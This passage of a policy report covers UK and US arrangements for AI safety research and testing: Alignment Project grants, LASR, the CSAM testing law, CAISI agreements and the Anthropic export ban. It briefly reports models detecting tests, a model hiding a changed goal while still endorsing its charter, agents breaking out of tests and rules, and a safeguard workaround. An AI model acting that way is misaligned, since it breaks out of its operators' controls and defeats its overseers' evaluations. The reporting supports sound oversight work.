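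The paper also suggests that AISI gave the economists some freedom. AISI had announced that they would study how AI systems adapt to users and what the systems should remember or forget, but none of the paper's five worked examples is mainly about either subject. Later papers may be. Koh, who joined Bergemann and Morris on the paper, lists posts at Google DeepMind and Columbia. Google is not among the fund's backers.

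Another grant went to Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. In November, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposed a way to tell a catastrophe from a mere disappointment. The paper credits AISI but doesn't name the Alignment Project, so it probably came from this grant.

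An AI agent can do some good even if its results fall well short of the best possible ones, which theorists often use as the standard of comparison. Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, usually far lower, is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further an agent moves the outcome from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the worse the catastrophe.

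In an invented example, the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower the result to 99.9, a loss but not a catastrophe. An agent that lowers it to 10 has undone 90% of what made the world better than an arbitrary one. This definition is not a safety tool, and applying it to a real system would still require estimating both values.

### What academics gain and give up

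Researchers own whatever they develop with the grant, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In exchange, the fund gets a free, worldwide licence to use the results, which it can pass on to others. It could therefore let its corporate backers use a new safety method without paying the university. This could improve safety by helping developers adopt the method quickly, but it would also make the grants a cheap source of research for them.

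The rules on publication are less clear. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the project and the funder. It expected the usual grant rules to apply in most cases, with possible extra limits on start-ups that took venture capital. A researcher who wants to criticise a backer's product should therefore settle the publication terms before signing, but AISI told applicants that the funding agreement is typically not negotiable.

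Three research leaders at ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany won a two-year grant that pays five people to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. They plan to release their measurement tools and data as open source, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). This research matters to AISI because its own tests face the same problem.

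The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, but normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. A large university can wait for its money more easily than a small charity. The grant belongs to the university, so AISI ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves elsewhere. PhD students can work on a project but can't lead one unless the university employs them.

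Computing power is harder to value than cash. A cloud credit lets researchers run experiments in the donor's data centres, and an API credit lets them send requests to a company's model. Either can make possible a study that a university could not otherwise afford. But a £5 million credit may cost the donor much less than that, especially if the donor has spare capacity, and researchers can spend it only with that donor. They may become paying customers when the credits run out. With API credits, the company can change or withdraw the model mid-study.

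Donated AI credits don't always lead to research. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics AI credits, accounts or computing time, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six did not state how long the access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda also described winning a 25-seat account and asking a US university, which requires a review of even free AI tools, for permission to use it. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket.

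One professor's wait proves little about other universities, and the Alignment Project was not among the ten programmes. AISI's grantees also have to report regularly, so it should notice if they aren't using their credits. But the total value of the credits is a poor measure of how much research they paid for.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

LASR is closer to the security services than the Alignment Project is. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, launched it in November 2024 with more than £8 million of government money, according to *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024). The University of Oxford lists LASR's government members as the Foreign Office, DSIT, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. TechRound also lists the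 Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute provide much of the research. Plexal, an innovation company, finds businesses to work with them. Cisco became the laboratory's first technology partner in 2025 and then joined Plexal in a call for companies with AI security products or skills, according to Plexal. Cisco stressed the need to build security into AI agents from the start. Research that draws attention to this need could help Cisco's business, because it sells security products.

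LASR says in *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* that its industrial partners' experience of building and protecting AI systems helps to "guide research focus". This is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to solve practical problems. LASR also aims to sell the results of its research, but a threat that no partner would make money from fixing could easily get less attention.

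The laboratory shares some of its findings on its website. Outsiders will probably never see all of its work, since research on attacks is sensitive and GCHQ's information is exempt from freedom of information law. Academics who join must accept more secrecy than they would with an ordinary grant. This can be a disadvantage for young researchers, who need published papers to get their next job.

### The Alan Turing Institute under pressure

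The Turing Institute's trustees are legally responsible for its strategy, so ministers can't simply order it to change direction. But the institute relies on public money, including a five-year, £100 million grant it received in 2024.

Ministers have used that dependence to press the institute for changes. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the institute's chair and a former head of Amazon's British business. Kyle wanted the institute to concentrate on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", and called for changes in its leadership. He added that the government could review the institute's long-term funding the following year. The institute promised to do more defence and security work. In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the institute could collapse if it lost its funding. Jean Innes, the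 chief executive, announced her resignation in September.

The public pays for the Turing Institute, so Kyle could reasonably ask it to work on national priorities. But the letter also showed academics that ministers could threaten their funding over their choice of subjects. It came only months after Kyle had told AISI to leave bias and freedom of speech to others. If the Turing Institute also moves towards security, fewer public bodies will be left to study those questions.

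### Do the donors steer the research?

Research sponsors can influence results without asking anyone to falsify them. Drug trials that a manufacturer pays for are more likely to favour its product than other trials are. An AI company could likewise favour research that makes its products easier to sell over research that suggests it should delay them.

There is some documentary evidence of company influence at the Alignment Project. Backers may score proposals by their own criteria, and a member of OpenAI's board advises on the fund's direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our priority research areas* also refers applicants to lists of research ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, whose chief executive also advises the fund. But AISI wrote its own questions and invited proposals outside them, and none of this shows that a company blocked a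 project or changed a finding. Kyle's letter to the Turing Institute is much clearer evidence of steering, in that case by the government.

The published work so far gives some reassurance. Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that helps to run AISI's library of tests, used money from the fund to examine "alignment midtraining", a method that OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about. Developers first train a model on documents about the values they want it to have, then teach it to act as an assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect can be very fragile.

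Researchers trained a model on documents about a charter of rules for choosing the crews of trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, this second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so a developer that only chatted with it could have missed the change.

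A company that wanted only flattering research would not have chosen this study. But Baines and colleagues had to use models that anyone can download. They warn that the leading companies may apply the method differently in private, and ask them to be more open about it. Outside researchers can be unable to check the most important systems even when they are completely free to publish.

OpenAI's reasons for giving the money fit this pattern. It said that frontier laboratories are uniquely placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and unusual ideas. This division of labour is sensible, but it also suits OpenAI, since theorists are less likely than testers to find a fault in one of its products, though it would be a guess to say that OpenAI had this in mind.

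The fund has better safeguards than a grant from a single company. Because its backers pool their money, a researcher depends less on any one of them, and public criteria and expert review make it harder to favour particular applicants. These safeguards do less to limit funders' influence on the choice of subject, because a panel can only judge the proposals it receives, and researchers tend to propose what they think the funders want. The fund only supports work on reducing the risks from misaligned AI, so a study of its backers' market power, for example, would probably not qualify.

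About 740 applicants didn't get a grant, and AISI gave no individual feedback to those it turned down. It holds the panel's assessments and any scores the companies submitted. If it published a comparison of the two by subject, with names removed, outsiders could see whether the companies and the independent reviewers favoured different research.

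## Legal permission to test AI models for child abuse imagery

Until recently, it was illegal in Britain to test whether an AI model would produce child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing such material is a crime whether it comes from a camera, editing software or AI, and the law made no exception for developers checking their own products. If a model produced an illegal image during a test, the tester could be prosecuted. Most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Child protection charities faced the same barrier.

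On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular organisations to test AI models for child abuse imagery. The Bill already contained a narrower power to investigate programs built to make this material. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the amendment widened this power to cover AI models in general, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images of people who have not consented.

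### What the law allows so far

The Bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the testing power, section 111, came into force on 29 June 2026. The section lets a secretary of state make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges for what they do during a test. The defence applies only after both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations and a minister has then authorised the tester. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that either step had happened. If neither has, a developer that runs such a test still takes the legal risk that the government promised to remove.

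The Act defines testing by its purpose. A tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a piece of technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology could be used to create it. Ministers decide most of the other details.

| Question | What the Act settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test? | Only those a secretary of state authorises | Which organisations, and how many |
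| Which crimes does the defence cover? | A list of offences for each part of the UK | Later changes to the list, which Parliament must approve |
| On what conditions? | Ministers may set conditions but need not | Security, staff welfare, reporting of results |
| What if a tester breaks them? | Any new offence can carry only a fine | Whether to create one, and when to suspend or withdraw permission |
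| Who pays for the scheme? | The government may charge fees to recover its costs | Whether it will charge, and how much |
| Must anyone test? | No | Nothing, since the section contains no power to order a test |

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, promised the Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The regulations will have to set out these safeguards, because the Act does not. They will also have to specify whether a tester who breaks a condition loses the defence. If so, the tester could face prosecution for the original offence as well as a fine.

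The defence is also limited to offences under the laws of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, so it can't protect an American developer's staff from American law. Foreign developers might have to do this testing in Britain or leave it to a British body.

### Who would do what, and who would pay

The Home Office drafted the power and expects to run the authorisations and check that testers keep to their conditions. The UK government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), said the technology secretary would share the power to choose testers. The July 2026 reorganisation abolished that job. The power survives because the Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any secretary of state, but the Act doesn't specify which department will work with the Home Office.

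The government named as likely testers AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material online and gets it removed. A developer knows its own model best and can fix it, while an outside charity has less reason to overlook a fault. According to the Home Office's memorandum, ministers could also authorise officials in their own or another department, which would presumably include AISI.

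AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". This limit is sensible because material could leak from each additional tester, but it could exclude small companies, whose models may be no safer than those of large ones.

AISI and the Home Office are to design the conditions with advice from industry, charities, police and academics. Developers therefore have a say in the rules they would test under, and they have an interest in conditions that are cheap to meet. The government also promised a group of experts to help protect data, prevent leaks and support the staff who do the testing.

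AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, have published a protocol on what developers and model-hosting websites should do about the risks, including those that testing reveals. Companies are not required to follow it. AISI also acknowledges that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people download and run on their own computers.

The Act lets ministers charge fees to recover what they spend on authorising and supervising testers, but neither the Act nor the memorandum explains who would pay for a charity's staff, secure equipment and counselling. A developer can treat its own costs as part of making a product, whereas a charity would need a grant, donations or payment from the companies whose models it tests. Payment from those companies would create a conflict of interest.

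### How this differs from a memorandum

Peers debated the wording of the testing power, voted on a rival proposal and could question a minister in public, whereas the government's agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took effect when ministers and companies signed them. In January 2026, a Scottish Parliament committee also decided to question the Scottish and UK governments about the power. Ministers must consult the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's justice department before making regulations on matters those countries control.

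Unlike a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a statute can change what counts as a crime. An MoU would have given a company no defence in court, even if a minister had wanted it to test. The Act also allows sanctions, which the MoUs do not, so a careless tester could lose its permission and pay a fine.

Parliament must approve the regulations but will have much less control over individual permissions. The memorandum says that authorisations need no parliamentary procedure because choosing a tester is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The Home Office wants to act quickly when testers or technology change, which is a fair reason not to hold a vote on each authorisation but does not justify keeping testers' names secret. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish the names, testers to tell the government what they find, or developers to fix faults before release.

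### Should testing be compulsory?

Campaigners, including the children's charity NSPCC, called for developers to be required to test their models as soon as the government announced the amendment. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a call for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision".

In the Lords, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who had worked on the issue since 2023, made most of the case. She welcomed the defence but called it "permission, not obligation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). Her Amendment 209 would have made every provider of an online service, including generative AI, assess the risk that people could use it to create child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Reports would have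 gone to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or to the National Crime Agency if the Online Safety Act 2023 did not cover the service. Ofcom could have used its existing powers against a provider that failed to act, and the agency could have fined one up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

This was a duty to assess risk rather than to test models. Compulsory testing would have had to wait for the new regulations, because Parliament could hardly order companies to run a test that was still a crime. Companies could have started assessing risk at once, since they can examine their training data and safeguards without producing anything illegal.

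Hanson refused the amendment, saying it would duplicate the Online Safety Act, create legal uncertainty and draw the police into work that belonged with Ofcom. He said the testing defence would help companies that wanted to find weaknesses in AI models. He also announced another government amendment, tabled that day, that would let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services it did not cover, such as chatbots. Providers of those services would then have to assess risks and protect users from illegal material.

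Kidron replied that officials had told her the new amendment would cover only chatbots, not generative models in general. She had offered to withdraw her own amendment if the minister could say that the law already covered what hers did, or soon would, but he did not. Existing law did leave a gap. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), Ofcom had explained that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them.

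Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, supported the amendment's aim but doubted its method. He said that companies would write their own assessments, and that the amendment set no standard for judging them or for dealing with a superficial one. Kidron answered that Parliament usually creates a duty first and lets Ofcom and the government write the guidance. Lord Pannick, a lawyer, added that parents who sued a company over harm to their children would have a much stronger case if the company had broken a legal duty to assess the risk.

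The Lords rejected the amendment on 2 March 2026 by 145 votes to 121. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) page shows that Labour peers cast 139 of the votes against. Only 11 Conservatives voted, all in favour, so the amendment would probably have passed if their party had backed it.

The government was right that one regulator with one set of duties would be simpler than two, but its use of the testing defence to argue against a duty was weaker. A defence helps companies that already want to test, but it doesn't make a company test if it would rather save the money or avoid a record that it knew about a fault. Several peers cited the Grok scandal of a few weeks earlier, in which some of the sexualised images showed children. Kidron said people had reported that risk the previous July. Permission to test might have helped xAI if it had asked, but xAI could also have released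 the same product without asking.

The finished Act does include measures on chatbots, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026). As Hanson described them, these too depend on later regulations. Websites that carry the images will have more definite legal duties than companies whose models can make them. If Parliament approves, Ofcom expects new duties for platforms to begin in early 2027, including a duty to ban users who generate or share abuse material, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

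### What the IWF's figures measure

The government's case for the law relied heavily on the IWF's counts, which use several different units.

| What the IWF counted | Period in each year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with AI-made abuse material | January to October | 199 | 426 |
| Individual AI-made images and videos | January to October | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| AI-made videos | Whole year | About 13 | 3,443 |

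In November 2025 the government's headline was that reports had "more than doubled". Each report is of a web page, which may hold one image or many. The government explained in a note at the end of its press release that the number of individual images and videos fell by about 14% over the same ten months. The material also became more severe, with the share in the most serious legal category rising from 41% to 56%.

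The figure for videos comes from the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May 2026, which describes a rise of 26,385%. That implies the IWF found about 13 videos in 2024. The percentage is large mainly because the starting number was small, but more than 3,000 videos in a year is still a serious problem.

In October 2026, the IWF reported more AI-made images between January and June than in all of 2025, according to a press summary on its page *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools’ ability*.

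All these figures count what the IWF's analysts found and confirmed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. They aren't estimates of how much material exists or how many children it has harmed. They also don't show which models made it. This limits what they can show about the law's effect, because testing a company's new model does little about an older one that an offender has downloaded and altered. The Act deals with altered models through a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted for abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

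### The IWF's position

The IWF is a natural choice as a tester because its staff already do work that would be criminal for almost anyone else. According to the BBC's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, it is one of the few charities in the world licensed to search actively for child abuse imagery. It also works with companies on related problems, and in November 2026 it joined the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an effort to identify people who pay for abuse material.

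The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) welcomed the proposal in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) and expected to be among the designated bodies. The main statistics for the law therefore came from an organisation that stood to gain a new role under it. Officials should not rely on the IWF alone to judge whether the testing has worked, though its interest in the law is no reason to doubt its counts, which the government published in enough detail to show that one of them had fallen.

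The IWF's funding is a harder problem, because some of it comes from technology companies that join as members. If the IWF tested a member's model and found it unsafe, it would have to fail a company that helps fund it. Having many paying members would make it less dependent on any one of them, as pooled money does at the Alignment Project, but it would still depend on the industry as a whole. The IWF has published figures that embarrass the industry, and its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said safety must be "baked into new technology by design". But criticising the industry in general, as AISI's warnings also do, is easier than failing a named product.

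Developers that test their own models have a more direct conflict of interest than the IWF, so excluding the IWF would not make the system more independent. To manage these conflicts, ministers could require each tester, as a condition of permission, to declare any money it receives from the model's developer and to send its results to the Home Office and the developer at the same time. Existing rules are unlikely to address the problem, because the conflict checks in procurement law would not normally apply to an authorisation, and freedom of information law does not cover the IWF, a private charity.

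## The United States: research agreements and pre-release tests

American developers have also agreed to let their government test their AI models. But the US government has much more power over these companies than the British government does, because it can restrict their exports and buys their products for its armed forces. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that called for voluntary reviews of new models. Ten days later the administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both models off worldwide.

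### The NIST consortium

The American partnership with the most members is a research consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. It began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and more than 280 organisations joined it to develop ways to measure and test AI.

Each member signs a CRADA, the standard contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members can contribute expertise, products, data or AI models. NIST screens every applicant. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals can't join on their own behalf. The agreement must name everyone who works on the consortium for a member, including people who help only briefly or never deal with NIST.

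Members normally keep their own inventions, as under any CRADA, and the government can use them for free. NIST must keep a member's trade secrets confidential, and it may withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. Either side can usually end a CRADA by giving written notice.

The rules on publicity are stricter. An amendment that NIST sent to members in 2026 lets them describe their part in the consortium only in a set form of words, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products there. This stops a company from advertising its membership as a safety certificate. NIST also tells members to send it drafts of outside publications, such as opinion articles, for clearance. It presumably means articles about the consortium, although it doesn't say so. A member university or campaign group could therefore need NIST's approval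 before criticising the consortium's work in a newspaper.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the name. Existing members had to sign an amendment to accept the changes, and a member that objected could presumably refuse and leave. The consortium now also aims to encourage AI adoption and promote American technology. These aims are in tension with measuring how well that technology works, since a poor result could make it harder to promote.

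Most of the consortium's planned output is guidance rather than software. One of its six task groups is writing "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that private standards bodies can develop further. Others are working on templates for documenting AI models and datasets, and on a set of tools for assessing AI's risks. NIST also revived a group on chemical and biological security. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August, which suggests that the consortium had been fairly inactive.

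Its members did contribute to a document that NIST published on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents where an AI agent takes significant action without being told to and breaks its operator's rules or security controls. The definition excludes cases where an attacker gave the agent hidden instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigured systems frequently, and should build ways to stop the agents quickly.

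This is practical advice after a summer in which several companies' models broke out of their tests. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies wrote the document and a consortium task group on agents gave feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the consortium added. By then the consortium had been renamed again, to the NIST SI Consortium, because Trump had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI, NIST's testing centre, became CAISSI for the same reason.

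### What the companies agreed with CAISI

Consortium members don't have to let the government test an unreleased model. CAISI arranges such tests through separate agreements with individual developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. This work led to the joint tests of 2025, which prompted both companies to repair their products.

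On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The public knows about the terms mostly from the announcements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards, and experts from across government can take part in the evaluations. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

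The announcement doesn't specify how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether it must fix the faults CAISI finds, or what happens if it refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The American agreements may promise more access than most of the British ones, but the British government published its general agreements in full.

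The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, removed the May announcement from its website within a week. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department did not immediately explain the removal.

The most likely background is a dispute inside the administration, which The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described as a fight among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who wanted to leave the industry alone. There is no sign that the agreements ended. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that CAISI was still operating, and that the new link suggested the testing arrangements were still in place. But outsiders have little hope of checking whether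 either side keeps to an agreement if an agency can withdraw the only public description of it without giving a reason.

### How Anthropic lost and regained its models

The June ban began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, warned the administration that it had found a way around the safeguards of the Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was the first senior official to hear of it. A US official told Axios that the government then ran its own tests.

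On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at Trump's direction. A letter then imposed the ban through export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). When Amodei called back to point out that the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

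Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA decided its changes were not good enough and asked for more. On 26 June the government let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls four days later, and the models became publicly available again on 1 July. Much of this account comes from one unnamed US official, so it may be biased in the government's favour.

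In an open letter to the administration, cyber-security experts disputed Amazon's alarm, writing that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the government shut down one company's products over a fault that its competitors' products shared. That could be justified, because a weakness in the safeguards matters more if the model is unusually good at hacking, as AISI had found Mythos to be in April. But the administration did not disclose the concern when it issued the order, so outsiders could not judge whether the difference in treatment was fair.

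OpenAI had a milder experience. Discussions with the administration led it to limit access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic. No export order against OpenAI has become public. Daily technical talks with officials followed, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. According to Axios, OpenAI did not know what was said in the government's talks with Anthropic, so it could not easily learn from them what officials wanted.

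### The confidential framework

Trump signed an order on 2 June to make such reviews more systematic. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the president scrapped it in May. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. The NSA's director uses these benchmarks to decide whether a model is powerful enough for early review as a "covered frontier model".

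A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and officials choose these partners together. The partners may receive the model before the public does, so the government could see it well over a month before its general release. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

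The law firm Ropes & Gray argued in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the system is voluntary in form but creates "significant institutional architecture". The Congressional Research Service was more concerned that a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The benchmarks cover only cyber-attacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

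The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gave NIST only a consulting role. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had also told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

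That instruction worried Ted Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party. On 26 June he asked the White House to let CAISI publish again as far as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe models. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, but wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

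CAISI has not recovered its position. In November it was still not publishing research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

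An official told Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. On 4 August the administration went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and told them it would not release the text. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described that version as a draft, so it may have changed since. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials also planned a public event to promote the framework later that month.

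Secrecy is a practical problem for a voluntary scheme because companies can't sensibly volunteer for a process they know nothing about. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that weren't at the briefing might not take part for this reason. The largest developers could then deal with a system they had helped to shape, while a small company would learn about it only when officials took an interest in its model.

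### What the senators asked

The day before the briefing, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the White House and three departments. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but they criticized the process as "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" and made nine requests for information.

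Several of the senators' questions concerned the central issues in the June episode. They asked what standard a model must fail before the government restricts it, which officials decide, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak, or a fault that a developer can fix, from a capability too dangerous to release. Other questions were what legal authority lets officials request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls, how officials record such requests, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

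The senators also argued that unpredictable bans help China, because customers who fear losing an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. Their stronger example is from July, when an OpenAI model broke into a company's network and the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models hindered the work. Developers who respond to vague official demands by making their models refuse more may hinder defenders as well as attackers.

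The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 9 September, after that deadline, 28 organisations were still asking Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

### When the tester can also ban the product

A British official who wants a model fixed can only try to persuade the developer. The US Commerce Department has more leverage, because it houses CAISI and also issued the June export order. When CAISI told Anthropic that its repairs were inadequate, the company could hardly refuse to do more, because its two best models were off the market until officials were satisfied. In effect, the government had made its approval compulsory for those models, although the president's order said it did not authorise compulsory approval. This did not breach the president's order, which does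 not limit the government's powers under export law.

This makes it hard to tell how voluntary the tests are. A developer can decline an early test, but it doesn't know whether officials would then be quicker to restrict its model. After the ban, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both may have cooperated willingly, as they had before. But a US official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood it needed to be "on the same side as the government" to succeed, and other developers could conclude the same.

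The threat of a ban can improve safety, as when CAISI got Anthropic to make further repairs within three weeks. It could also make companies less open, since officials might shut down a model after its developer reports a fault. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic order would affect companies' compliance. There is no evidence so far that a company has hidden a fault to avoid a ban, but this would be hard to detect.

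The government's role as a customer also affects its incentives. In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In June Trump told national security bodies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A government that depends on a model has a good reason to test it thoroughly, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about its faults or to accept a risk to the public for a military advantage.

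Companies have government contracts at stake. Before the May testing agreements, the administration had removed Anthropic from a Pentagon contract over alleged safety-related constraints, according to The Next Web. A developer could conclude that it will lose government business if it sets strict rules on how its models are used. The British agreement with Google DeepMind includes a promise that it will not affect later purchases, but the American announcements include no similar promise.

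Officials gave a technical reason for the June ban, and the public evidence doesn't show that it was a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. The government was also negotiating over OpenAI's model, and it lifted the ban once agency heads had approved the repairs, as one would expect if the fault was the real concern. But without a published standard, neither side could show whether officials had treated Anthropic fairly. The same uncertainty applies to the later request that developers delay British testing.

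### How much secrecy is justified?

The administration has a reasonable case for acting quickly and keeping some things secret. Models change every few months, while Congress can take years to pass a law. CAISI drafted its agreements to be flexible for this reason. The June order calls for cooperation with industry instead of "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to protect companies' confidential information. Companies might share less without that protection.

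Secrecy about weaknesses is even easier to defend, as it was with the Home Office's deepfake test files. On 3 December officials and AI companies discussed recent discoveries the companies had made that affect the security of cryptography. The government judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It would be reckless to publish the details of such findings before engineers had replaced the affected systems.

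The critics mostly accept this. The 28 organisations wrote that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, and the senators offered to receive sensitive answers in a classified annex. They want the procedure published: which models qualify, who decides, on what standard, and how a company can object. Publishing this would help an attacker very little. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, and the order does not require it to classify anything beyond the benchmarks.

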